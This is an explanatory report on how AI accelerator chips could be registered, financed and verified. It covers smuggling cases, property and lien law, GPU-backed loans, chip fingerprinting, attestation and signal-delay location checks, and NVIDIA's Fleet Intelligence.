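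A sale may also be discovered when the holder wants to borrow money. Berlinski writes in *The Serial Number* that Bloomberg found a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of 72 restricted NVIDIA chips as security for a $14 million loan. The company had put the rack's serial number on its loan application. This is probably the rack that Gigabyte traced to its Malaysian customer.

*OHGOOD* suggests a deposit to discourage owners from leaving sales unreported. The chip's developer would pay perhaps 5% of the chip's cost, and whoever was the registered owner each year would receive part of it back, over, say, five equal yearly instalments. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, returned at $400 a year. The operator's 600 chips would bring in $240,000 a year, so an honest operator would soon ask why it wasn't the registered owner. Someone buying smuggled chips might be willing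 to give up $2,000 per chip for secrecy, and the distributor could then keep collecting the instalments on chips it had already sold.

### Chip, server, rack or cluster?

Registering the 125 servers instead of the 1,000 chips would take fewer entries, and the entries would match the invoices. But a server registry wouldn't record the warranty replacement. A dishonest owner could also take the chips out of a server, report the server as scrapped and sell the chips. If the registry recorded racks, the same trick would hide 72 chips at a time.

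The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance* proposes a registry of large clusters. Their owners would report location, capacity and changes of possession, especially if part of a cluster went to a country outside the agreement. A cluster registry would involve fewer companies and much less paperwork, but it needs a minimum cluster size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data centres might have to register if they use more than 1 megawatt, which corresponds to about 1,000 H100s. If the chips in the example are H100s, the original 1,000 are near that threshold. After the resale, the distributor has 400 and the operator has 600, so an ordinary sale could take all of them off the register.

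*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes a separate registry of chips, which owners would update at each sale, and rates both registries as feasible within a year. Individual chips seem the best unit to record, because a chip registry can still handle whole servers and racks. If it stores each chip's server and rack numbers, a seller can propose the transfer of all 72 chips in a rack by entering one rack number. When a technician replaces a chip, only one link in the rack's record changes.

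### Who should keep the ledger?

A government can enforce its registry with penalties and check the entries against export licences and customs declarations, but it may know little about sales that begin abroad. Malaysia has no list of the companies importing NVIDIA's chips and has asked the United States for one so that it can create registry records, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

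Foreign companies may also distrust a database that belongs to one government. In a commentary on American chip rules, Fudan University objects that applicants would have to disclose highly sensitive commercial information, such as a data centre's purpose, and that the transparency would be largely one-way.

An industry body could start sooner, because chip and server makers already have the serial numbers. Its members could refuse warranty service for chips whose holders hadn't registered them, which would give resellers a reason to report sales. But members would be checking up on their own customers, and few companies would want their competitors to see their sales. *OHGOOD*'s independent non-profit would avoid some of these conflicts, though it would still rely on governments to prosecute false reports.

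Several organisations each hold a full copy of a shared cryptographic ledger, such as a blockchain. Companies sign their entries with private keys, and the ledger groups the entries into batches. Each batch includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous batch. Changing even one character of an old entry changes its batch's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next batch. A forger would have to recompute every later batch and persuade the other organisations to accept the new version.

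This protects against secret changes to the records. If the distributor in the example learned of an investigation, it might bribe a clerk to backdate the missing resale. The clerk could perhaps overwrite the old entry in an ordinary database without leaving a trace, but in a shared ledger the altered copy would conflict with everyone else's. This protection is most useful to governments that don't trust one another to run the database.

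A shared ledger can't ensure that the original entry is true. If the distributor and a front company both sign for 600 chips that went somewhere else, every copy will contain the same false entry, and nobody can remove it. The signatures prove only which keys approved the statement. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking chips on a blockchain but report no test of the idea, and elsewhere in the same proposal they recommend a centralised database.

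If an operator goes bankrupt and its private key is lost when its staff leave, nobody can sign over its servers. Someone then needs the power to override the shared ledger, which brings back the trusted administrator that the ledger was supposed to replace.

A central registry can get most of the same protection more simply. It would keep every entry, correct mistakes by adding new ones, and send a hash of the whole register to several outside organisations each day. If someone later altered an old entry, an auditor could recompute the hash for that day and find that it no longer matched the one sent out. This is probably enough unless the governments involved can't agree on anyone to run the registry.

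### Who may read it?

*OHGOOD* describes several options for who could see the register. Under the strictest, each government would see only the chips in its own country. The non-profit could also share the whole register with all the governments in a treaty, admit a group of vetted organisations, or publish everything. *OHGOOD* argues for publication by default because it would make dangerous uses harder to hide, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes the locations of nuclear reactors.

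Publishing the register also has drawbacks. *OHGOOD* warns that thieves might combine it with ship or aircraft tracking to find valuable chips in transit, and that governments may not want to reveal secure sites. It suggests publishing some entries late and releasing sensitive locations only as totals or to trusted partners. Those measures would do little to help a cloud company hide the size of its latest order from competitors.

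Buyers and lenders rarely need the whole register. They could enter a serial number and a company's name to check whether that company was the registered holder. If the rack in Shanghai was the one Gigabyte had sold to Malaysia, and nobody had reported a resale, the bank would have got a "no" before it lent the $14 million.

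## Does a registry entry prove ownership?

A court must treat a registry entry as proof of ownership only if the statute behind the registry gives it that effect. Otherwise, the court has to look at the sales themselves. A "no" from a registry would have warned the bank in Shanghai, but it would not have settled who owned the rack.

### What a bad seller can pass on

Sellers generally can't transfer better title than they have. If a thief takes eight accelerators from a warehouse and sells them to a university, neither the university nor anyone who later buys them from it gets title, however honest the university was and however much it paid.

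This rule, applied strictly, would force every buyer to investigate every previous sale, so legislators have made exceptions for buyers who act in good faith. The American exceptions are in section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states enact with small variations. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Power to transfer; good faith purchase of goods; "entrusting"* includes the rule and the official comments on it.

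One exception is voidable title, which is ownership that the original seller has a right to cancel, usually because the buyer cheated. The buyer can still pass good title to someone else who pays for the goods in good faith, because the original seller, unlike a burglary victim, chose to hand them over. This applies even if the buyer lied about who they were, paid with a bad cheque or committed a fraud that criminal law treats as theft.

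Under this exception, a buyer can become the legal owner of smuggled chips. If a front company gets servers from their maker by lying about where it will install them, it has committed fraud, but under American law it probably has at least voidable title. A later buyer who doesn't know about the lie can then become the owner. Breaking a promise not to resell is usually just a breach of contract and doesn't stop title from passing. The company in Shanghai may therefore have owned the rack it pledged, even if nobody had permission to send it there. That would depend on Malaysian and Chinese law, and on sales that nobody has made public.

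The UCC also protects some buyers when an owner entrusts goods to a merchant who deals in goods of that kind. The merchant can then transfer the owner's rights to a "buyer in ordinary course of business", roughly a customer who buys in the usual way without knowing that the sale violates anyone's rights. If a cloud operator sends 40 accelerators for repair to a firm that also sells used ones, and the firm sells them to such a buyer, the buyer keeps them and the operator can only sue the firm for money. If the firm only did repairs, the operator could get its chips back.

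A false record can help a buyer too. The textbook chapter *Title from Nonowners* describes a 2008 Washington case in which Dimension Funding had leased out a Volkswagen. Someone forged the signature of Dimension's manager to release the company's interest on the car's title, and a man named Seabold later bought the car in good faith. The court let him keep it because Dimension had given up possession voluntarily. Other courts might not, since a person who rents something normally has no title to sell.

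Countries have different rules on whether a buyer can become the owner of stolen goods, and courts usually apply the law of the place where the goods were when they were sold. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), thieves had stolen works of art from an English owner, and an Italian bought them in Italy and sent them to London for auction. The English court held that Italian law, which protects good-faith buyers much more than English law does, decided who owned them. A chip stolen in Texas might likewise gain a lawful new owner if someone bought it in good faith in a country with similar law.

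### Land: filed deeds and guaranteed titles

In most of the United States, a county office files copies of deeds without checking that the sellers owned the land. The buyer's lawyer or title company reads back through the deeds as evidence and forms an opinion on who owns the land. Owners have a good reason to record their deeds, because in most states an owner who doesn't can lose the land to a later buyer who paid for it without knowing of the earlier sale. But recording a forged deed doesn't make it valid, and many buyers take out title insurance against that risk.

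Robert Torrens introduced a different system in South Australia in 1858. Under Torrens registration, the registrar examines a transfer and then changes the register, and this change makes the buyer the owner. If a forger gets an innocent buyer onto the register, the buyer usually keeps the land and the former owner claims compensation, often from a public fund. In *Frazer v Walker* (1967), a New Zealand woman forged her husband's signature on a mortgage. The lenders registered the mortgage and later sold the property to Walker. Walker registered his purchase, and the husband lost the property.

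The non-profit registry that *OHGOOD* proposes would be closer to a deed office, because it would mostly rely on what companies report. Giving its entries the force of a Torrens register would be risky. An employee with access to an operator's account could transfer 1,000 chips to an accomplice, who could sell them to an honest buyer. The operator would then lose its title even though the chips never left the building. Land registrars can check each transfer carefully because land sales are slow and land doesn't move.

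### Loans: an index of debtors

A lender that takes goods as collateral gets a security interest, or lien, which is a right to seize and sell the goods if the borrower doesn't pay. The borrower remains the owner. To make the lien effective against other people, the lender must "perfect" it. Article 9 of the UCC lets the lender do this by filing a short notice called a financing statement, which names the borrower and the lender and indicates the collateral.

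The filing office indexes these notices by the borrower's name, so someone who has only a chip and its serial number has no name to search for. Duane Morris' *Creative Challenge to UCC Article 9 Filing Location Requirements Rejected* (2025) explains that the lender must file where the borrower is incorporated or organised, and reports that a federal bankruptcy appeals panel upheld this rule in 2025. If a Delaware company keeps chips in Texas, the place to search is therefore Delaware.

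The notice usually doesn't need serial numbers either, because the UCC allows a lender to describe the collateral as all the borrower's assets. If the lender wants to list particular chips, the list has to be in the filing. A notice that merely refers to an unattached document is insufficient, according to a non-binding commentary on the UCC quoted by GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms.

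According to Chambers' *Private Credit 2026* (2026), perfecting a security interest by possession or control is generally preferable to filing alone, partly because it may prevent third parties from acquiring better rights. Possession works well for share certificates, but a lender that locked up a borrower's accelerators would cut off the income meant to repay the loan.

One kind of filing, the "fixture filing", does depend on where the collateral is. It typically goes into the land records for the place where the building stands (White & Case, 2025). Fixtures are goods attached so firmly to a building that the law treats them as part of it. A data centre's cooling plant may qualify, but a server that slides out of a rack probably doesn't.

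### Aircraft: three records for one machine

A U.S. aircraft registration certificate does not prove ownership, even though only an aircraft's owner may register it. Under section 44103 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Registration of aircraft*, the certificate is conclusive evidence of the aircraft's nationality for international purposes, but it is "not evidence of ownership" in a proceeding where ownership is or may be in issue.

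The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't decide who owns an aircraft. Under the *Applicants* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, it registers whoever appears, from the application documents, to be the owner. The U.S. Code lets the FAA write rules for endorsing ownership information on certificates, but the agency doesn't endorse any.

The FAA also records bills of sale and liens for each aircraft, and these records can affect who owns it. In *Philko Aviation v. Shacket* (1983), a dealer sold a new aeroplane to the Shackets and promised to take care of the paperwork. He then sold the same aeroplane to Philko and gave the company the title documents. The US Supreme Court held that an unrecorded sale was invalid against innocent third parties, even though the Shackets had paid and taken delivery.

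The third record is the online International Registry for aircraft, set up under the Cape Town Convention of 2001. The convention governs how interests in mobile equipment are created, perfected and ranked (Goode, 2018). Creditors register their interests in aircraft, and anyone can search the registry by manufacturer, model and serial number. A registered interest generally beats one registered later or not at all. A buyer therefore takes the aircraft subject to any lien already registered, but free of unregistered liens, even ones the buyer knew about.

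A registry search can reveal that a bank claims a lien on an aircraft, but it does not prove that the borrower owned the aircraft when granting the lien.

Under the convention's aircraft protocol, large engines have their own registry entries, and installing an engine on another aircraft doesn't change who owns it. A similar rule for chips would help when a technician moves a lender's accelerators into someone else's server.

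### When the papers run out

Registries of cars, land and guns have long dealt with missing records. In many American states, a car owner who can't produce the usual papers can apply for a bonded title. The owner buys a bond from an insurer, and the insurer then compensates anyone who later proves a better claim. Texas requires a bond of one and a half times the car's value, lasting three years. The same rule would require a $60,000 bond for a $40,000 accelerator, though the applicant would pay only a fraction of that as a premium.

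A chip registry could use such bonds to admit existing chips whose early sales nobody can document. Insurers would probably charge more to insure chips with suspicious histories, or refuse to cover them.

Some states also have marketable-title acts, which extinguish old claims to land. Florida's act generally lets an owner rely on a chain of title going back at least 30 years and disregard older claims, unless their holders have filed them again or an exception applies. Thirty years is far too long for chips, so a chip registry might instead give claimants six months to file, after which later good-faith buyers could ignore unfiled claims. But a thief could then hold stolen chips for six months and sell them with clean titles, especially if the owner hadn't noticed the theft.

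A firearms trace in the United States normally identifies a gun's first retail buyer, who may have sold it years ago. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives takes the serial number to the manufacturer or importer, then to any wholesaler, and finally to the shop, which looks up its customer. The trace usually goes no further because federal law bars the bureau from building a central registry of gun owners and doesn't generally require private sellers to keep records. Gigabyte's trace of the rack in Shanghai also stopped at the first customer.

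### How lenders document a loan on GPUs

CoreWeave, an American cloud company that rents out accelerators, has borrowed heavily against them. It raised $2.3 billion in 2023, and Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* called the use of H100s as collateral unusual. In March 2026 an $8.5 billion CoreWeave facility became the first loan of this kind with an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). The collateral included a customer contract as well as computing equipment, so the rating does not reflect the chips alone.

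CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) sets the terms of a loan of up to $3.1 billion to CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a special-purpose company (one with a narrow business and separate assets and debts). The borrower must keep its own accounts, records and invoices, and have at least one independent manager or director whom the lenders approve. CoreWeave guarantees the loan and has a services agreement with the borrower. The separation is meant to keep CoreWeave's other creditors from taking the chips if CoreWeave fails.

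The borrower or one of its subsidiaries holds title to the servers, although a visitor who met CoreWeave's staff at the data centre might reasonably assume that CoreWeave owned them. Under some tax arrangements, an outside party, often a local development agency, may hold title instead to reduce a company's taxes. The borrowing group or the lenders' agent must then have a first-priority lien on the equipment.

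Within 60 days of each borrowing, the borrower must give the lenders the serial numbers of the racks it has bought with the money. It doesn't have to compile the serial numbers of individual GPUs, but if certain companies, whose names the public copy omits, send it a document listing those numbers, it must make commercially reasonable efforts to give the lenders a copy. The lien on the equipment doesn't depend on either list, because the lenders perfect it by filing financing statements in the United States and the equivalent documents in Canada. The serial numbers mainly help the lenders identify the equipment if they have to find it.

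The agreement lets the borrower sell surplus and worn-out property in the ordinary course of business, but this exception does not cover GPU servers. The lenders' agent can arrange visits to inspect the equipment, though the borrower has to pay for only one a year unless it defaults. The borrower must also report any theft or other loss above $80 million. At $40,000 per chip, a thief could take nearly 2,000 chips without reaching that amount. The borrower would have to report an unauthorised sale of any size as a breach of the agreement, but a borrower secretly selling chips would be unlikely to do so.

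### A borrower sells 500 pledged chips

A hypothetical borrower with a similar loan removes the boards from seven racks, which together hold 504 accelerators, and sells 500 of the accelerators to a university for $15 million. The university pays and takes delivery without knowing about the loan. The borrower then spends the money and becomes insolvent.

Suppose the chips originally cost $40,000 each and the lender advanced 71.42% of that, the share of equipment spending that CoreWeave's agreement allows before fees. The lender then has about $14.3 million at stake. The lender and the university are both honest, but one of them will probably lose most of its money.

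The borrower owned the chips, so it could transfer title to the university. Under Article 9, however, the lien normally follows the chips to their new owner. If the lender had filed its notice correctly, it could take the chips and sell them to recover what it was owed. The university could have found the notice by searching for the borrower's name, but it might not have thought to do so.

The outcome depends on the type of record. The table assumes that the university records its purchase wherever the system allows it.

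| Type of record | Lender recorded its lien | Lender did not record its lien | Borrower forged a release of the lien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deed-style recording | Lender wins | University wins | Lender wins |
| Torrens-style register | Lender wins | University wins | University wins and lender seeks compensation |
| Article 9 notice filing | Lender wins, unless the borrower is a chip dealer | University wins | Lender wins |
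| Cape Town-style registry | Lender wins, even if the borrower is a dealer | University wins | Uncertain |
| Chip registry without legal force | Article 9 decides | Article 9 decides | Article 9 decides |

The exception for dealers can be very expensive for lenders. If the borrower were a distributor selling from stock, the university would be a buyer in ordinary course and would normally take the chips free of the lien. According to the comments in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the lender has no reason to complain, because it accepted goods held for sale as collateral. A cloud company that regularly sold its old accelerators might also count as a dealer, and the parties could dispute how many sales were enough.

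If the borrower's parent sold the chips instead, the university would be in a weaker position. The parent operates the chips but doesn't own them, so the university would first have to show that it had received title. It might succeed if the parent also dealt in hardware, because the borrower would then have entrusted the chips to a merchant. Even then, the university would receive only the borrower's rights, and the lien would normally remain.

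Because liens are indexed by debtor, a second resale can hide a lien from the buyer. Suppose the university sells the chips to a start-up, which searches for liens under the university's name and finds none. The original lender's lien may still be valid. If the university's legal home is in a different state from the borrower's, the lender generally has a year to file in the university's state, and if the lender doesn't, a later buyer may take the chips free of the lien. During that year, the start-up can discover the lien only by tracing the chips back to the borrower.

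### What would change the result?

A chip registry without legal force could still provide evidence. It might show that the borrower had the chips before the sale, and the time of the university's search might show what the university knew when it paid. If most buyers checked the registry, a buyer who didn't would find it harder to claim good faith. But the lender would still win the basic case under Article 9.

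To reverse that result, a legislature would have to protect buyers who search by serial number and find no lien. British Columbia already has a similar rule for certain equipment, including vehicles and aircraft. If the lender's registration doesn't list the serial number, a buyer who doesn't know of the lien can take the equipment free of it. CoreWeave's agreement covers some Canadian subsidiaries, so its lenders already use the Canadian system. Adding accelerators to the list of serial-numbered goods might therefore be easier than creating a new kind of title.

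Under such a rule, the lender would lose unless it had registered the serial numbers of all 500 chips. Registering the numbers of the seven racks would not be enough, because the university bought loose boards and would find nothing when it searched for the chips' own numbers. Lenders would soon demand individual serial numbers from suppliers, and registries would have to accept them in bulk.

If a supplier replaced 25 of the 500 chips under warranty before the sale, the new ones would not be on the lender's original list. The lender would need a short grace period to add them, and during that time a buyer could not fully trust a search that showed no lien. The law would also need to specify who pays when the registry omits a lien by mistake or accepts a forged release. Without a compensation fund, an honest lender or buyer would bear the loss.

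No rule a country chose could guarantee a clean title abroad. A law in British Columbia might protect a buyer in Vancouver, but a court in Singapore could apply a different law to chips sold there. Giving liens on aircraft similar effects across borders required a treaty, the Cape Town Convention, and none of its protocols covers AI chips.

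## Can a physical chip be matched to its record?

A search by serial number protects a buyer only if the chip on offer is the one in the register. The number printed on a chip or server is the easiest identifier to read and to copy. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on replicas.

### Numbers that software can read

A GPU also stores identifiers electronically. Software on the server can read its serial number and its UUID, a longer code unique to that GPU. It can also read the version of the firmware, the chip's built-in software, but that can't distinguish between chips with the same update. Reading the identifiers through software is much faster than opening 95 servers, and a replica with no working chip inside can't return them.

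However, the reply passes through the server's own software, which the operator controls. An operator who had secretly sold a chip could alter the software to keep reporting the old number. Unaltered software can also report wrong numbers. The release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, a monitoring service, list a bug, since fixed, that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. Those duplicates might have looked like fraud to a registry that received them.

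### Keys inside the chip

Attestation checks a chip's identity using a secret key stored in the chip. At enrolment, the manufacturer puts the key in the chip and records the matching public key with the chip's serial number. To check the chip later, a verifier sends it a challenge, which is a new random number. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. The operator can block the reply, but changing it would make the signature invalid. The operator also can't reuse an earlier reply, because it won't match the new challenge.

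NVIDIA uses attestation mainly to check a GPU's configuration. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the results. NVIDIA's servers compare these results with reference values that the company generates with each firmware release, and return a pass or a fail. Any genuine, correctly configured GPU should pass, so a registry would also have to check which GPU had signed.

The secret key is a number, so it can leak just as model weights can. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that NVIDIA did not design this system to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip. Such an attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer with the key in Malaysia to answer challenges, and send the chip to China. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler would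 have to repeat the extraction for each one.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences that arise during manufacturing, even between GPUs of the same model. A program can detect some of these differences by making the GPU's many processing units race to a shared counter. On each unit, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) reads the counter and adds one to it. The value it reads shows how many other units got there first. The order varies from chip to chip, and the values collected over many rounds serve as the chip's fingerprint.

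The verifier also sends a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits before starting. A chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the fingerprints. The verifier could later send one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. It should use each seed only once, because the operator could save the reply, move the chip and reuse the reply if that seed came up again.

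To test the idea, Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the enrolled record and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the enrolled fingerprint with the smallest total difference from it, which identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, it was right every time.

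These are good results from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy in the paired runs goes down to 98.5%, and an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000 chips. A larger fleet would also have more pairs of chips with similar fingerprints by chance. Because the test always chose the nearest of the 24 enrolled chips, the accuracy figure doesn't show how often an unenrolled chip would pass as an enrolled one, an error that would help smugglers. Fingerprints from different chips were generally further apart than fingerprints from the same chip, so a registry could probably set a useful cut-off, but someone would have to measure how often it accepted the wrong chip or rejected the right one.

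Enrolment would also take time. A weekly check for five years needs 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would spend about an hour and 40 minutes testing each chip. Current holders would have to enrol chips that are already in use.

Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable after transport or a restart, at different temperatures, or over a chip's whole life. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip. They suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could still face a new one.

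A month later, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used a different fingerprint, the time each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. A customer can run the test on a rented GPU without special permissions or a manufacturer's key. The pattern of delays on one RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load. The test also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy.

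But those are two different products, and a registry mostly needs to distinguish chips of the same model, such as two H100s. The first product has 170 processing units and the second has 188, so counting the units is enough to tell them apart. Alpay and Alpay removed differences in average delay before comparing the patterns, but they concede that their result doesn't show that two chips of the same model can be told apart, and they cite earlier research for that claim.

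The study is more useful for checking which model a chip is. The processing units of an H200 fell into two groups of 66, and those of a newer B200 into two groups of 74, while those of an older V100 did not split this way. A customer paying for a B200 could therefore discover that the cloud company had supplied a V100 instead.

The table shows which deceptions would probably pass each type of check, assuming fingerprints work as well on large numbers of chips as they did on 24.

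| Deception | Printed label | Number read by software | Key | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead replica with a copied label | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Another chip of the same model, with a copied label and altered server software | Passes | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| The same substitute, with the original chip's extracted key | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |

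### How far away is the chip?

A valid signature shows which key produced the reply, but not where the chip is. Satellite positioning won't do because attackers can fake GPS signals and real ones often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Brass and Aarne concluded in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that measuring signal delay was the most promising alternative. In this method, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply.

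No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the challenge, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so

distance ≤ ½ × 10 ms × 300 km/ms = 1,500 km.

Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

The 1,500 km limit follows from the speed of light, while the 1,000 km limit also assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre. A smuggler might beat the 1,000 km limit with a radio link, since radio waves travel through air at nearly the speed of light. Both limits assume that the landmark is where its owner claims, its clock is accurate, and the reply came from the enrolled chip and not from a nearby computer with a copy of the chip's key.

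If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away by fibre, which is far enough to include Shanghai, but it may still be in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection. A fast reply can rule out a forbidden country because an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Slow replies prove very little, and if officials treated them all as suspicious, they would accuse many honest operators. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post that tries out the method, identifies frequent false positives as a potential problem.

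The time the chip spends computing its reply also makes it look farther away. This matters little if the computation is very short, but a fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel through fibre to a point 290,000 km away and back. The verifier would have to subtract the expected computing time. An operator who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds and could hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel warn about this trick. Their experiment tested only whether they could identify the chips, not locate them.

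Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because each reply puts the chip inside a circle around one landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay first timed signals between 30 landmarks and a rented machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik.

They did much better with a B200 and 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. They discarded one distant probe that reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of it, and the remaining probes together placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where it was supposed to be. For a V100 with fewer probes nearby, that distance was 270 km. Even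 44 km may not be precise enough to show which country a chip is in, since parts of Johor, Malaysia, are closer than that to Singapore.

Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint would stop a second machine near the landmark from answering on behalf of a chip elsewhere. This is plausible, but the second machine could be a chip of the same model, and their experiments didn't include two chips of the same model.

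### What does Fleet Intelligence check?

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already collects much of the information a registry would need. The operator installs an agent on each server, a small program whose source code is public, which sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the data include each GPU's serial number, UUID and firmware version, as well as the server's public and private internet addresses. The agent also reports temperature, power use, errors and how busy each GPU is.

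The information about location is weaker. Fleet Intelligence groups servers by "compute zone", but NVIDIA's *Inventory* explains that the operator supplies the zone's name through the agent. A server's public internet address can suggest which country it is in, but an operator can send its traffic through another country.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA also uses signal delay. Its list of collected data doesn't include signal delay. The release notes mention timing data from the agent to NVIDIA's servers, but the stated purpose is to monitor performance and fix faults. However, Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) relays a Reuters report from December 2025 that NVIDIA could estimate a chip's country from how long the chip took to communicate with the company's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud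 esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not explained how it will verify location during audits.

The agent supports NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to NVIDIA's *Usage*. But NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits attestation to Blackwell and newer chips. The H100s and H200s in the Hsu smuggling case were Hopper chips, so Fleet Intelligence could have read their serial numbers but not obtained a signed proof from them. Hopper chips can perform attestation, since Intel's *GPU Attestation* lists the H100 among the chips that Intel's service can check.

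The software was optional when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. By early November 2026, however, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

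On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the hundreds of thousands it says it has in its own cloud. The figure doesn't show how many of the enrolled GPUs support attestation, or whether the service has ever exposed a diverted chip.

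According to TecnoAndroid, NVIDIA has not announced when the requirement will start. It also has not announced what will happen to companies that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA publishes commands that let operators stop the agent, unenrol a server or collect data offline. Honest operators need these functions when they retire a server or work without a network connection. But a smuggler could use them too, so someone has to follow up when a server stops reporting.

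### The argument over location checks

NVIDIA's requirement applies only to some of its customers. The proposed Chip Security Act would legally require location verification, and much of the technical debate has been about that bill.

One objection concerns security. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit such features. AI Frontiers reports that critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that involved a backdoor.

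The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks would extend the existing attestation system through a software update, without adding any weakness to the hardware. This is a good answer to the worry about kill switches, because timing a chip's reply doesn't require the power to turn the chip off. NVIDIA says the Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data and can't change a server's settings. But location software would still create some risk, because a central database of serial numbers and internet addresses would be useful to thieves and spies even if nobody could use it to control a chip.

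Trade associations have also argued that the technology is untested and needs years of review. The Action Fund responds that NVIDIA has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful H100 demonstration. These demonstrations suggest that an honest operator could prove where its chips are. They are much weaker evidence that the system would stop a smuggler willing to extract keys, and Alpay and Alpay claim only that their method works for cooperative operators.

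The burden on honest companies seems modest, at least for the software. NVIDIA says the agent should use less than 500 MB of memory and 1% of a server's processor time. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) includes an interview with Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia. He complained that the new export licensing rules were time-consuming for customers who had already passed checks, but he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

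Chips that are switched off are a more serious problem because they can't answer a challenge. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said around the start of November 2026 that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed GPUs. Even a perfect count of running chips would have missed any in the unopened boxes he described to senators the following month. Some secure data centres also have no outside network connection, so their chips can't reply to a distant landmark even when running.

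Supporters of the bill accept that such sites need another method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill doesn't require a particular technology and would allow periodic visits instead.

Remote checks could make those visits much shorter. Suppose 90 of the 95 servers in the invented cluster respond from the right place, and the operator says the other five are in storage. An inspector then needs to visit only those five. The inspector can switch them on, disconnect them from the network so that no distant chip can respond for them, and send each of their 40 chips a challenge. The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed this test immediately, regardless of their stickers. But the inspector needs a power supply and enough time, and can't test the chips from photographs.

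### Who owns a chip that passes?

Suppose all 760 chips in the cluster sign their challenges and reply fast enough to be in the right city. If the finance company then sells them to a bank, the results will be the same. A chip's key doesn't change when its owner does, and a thief who has the chip can get it to sign a challenge as easily as the owner can.

The customer can also change without affecting the results. Megaspeed's GPUs could have passed every check in a Malaysian data centre while Alibaba was using them, and Fleet Intelligence might have shown only that they were in use.

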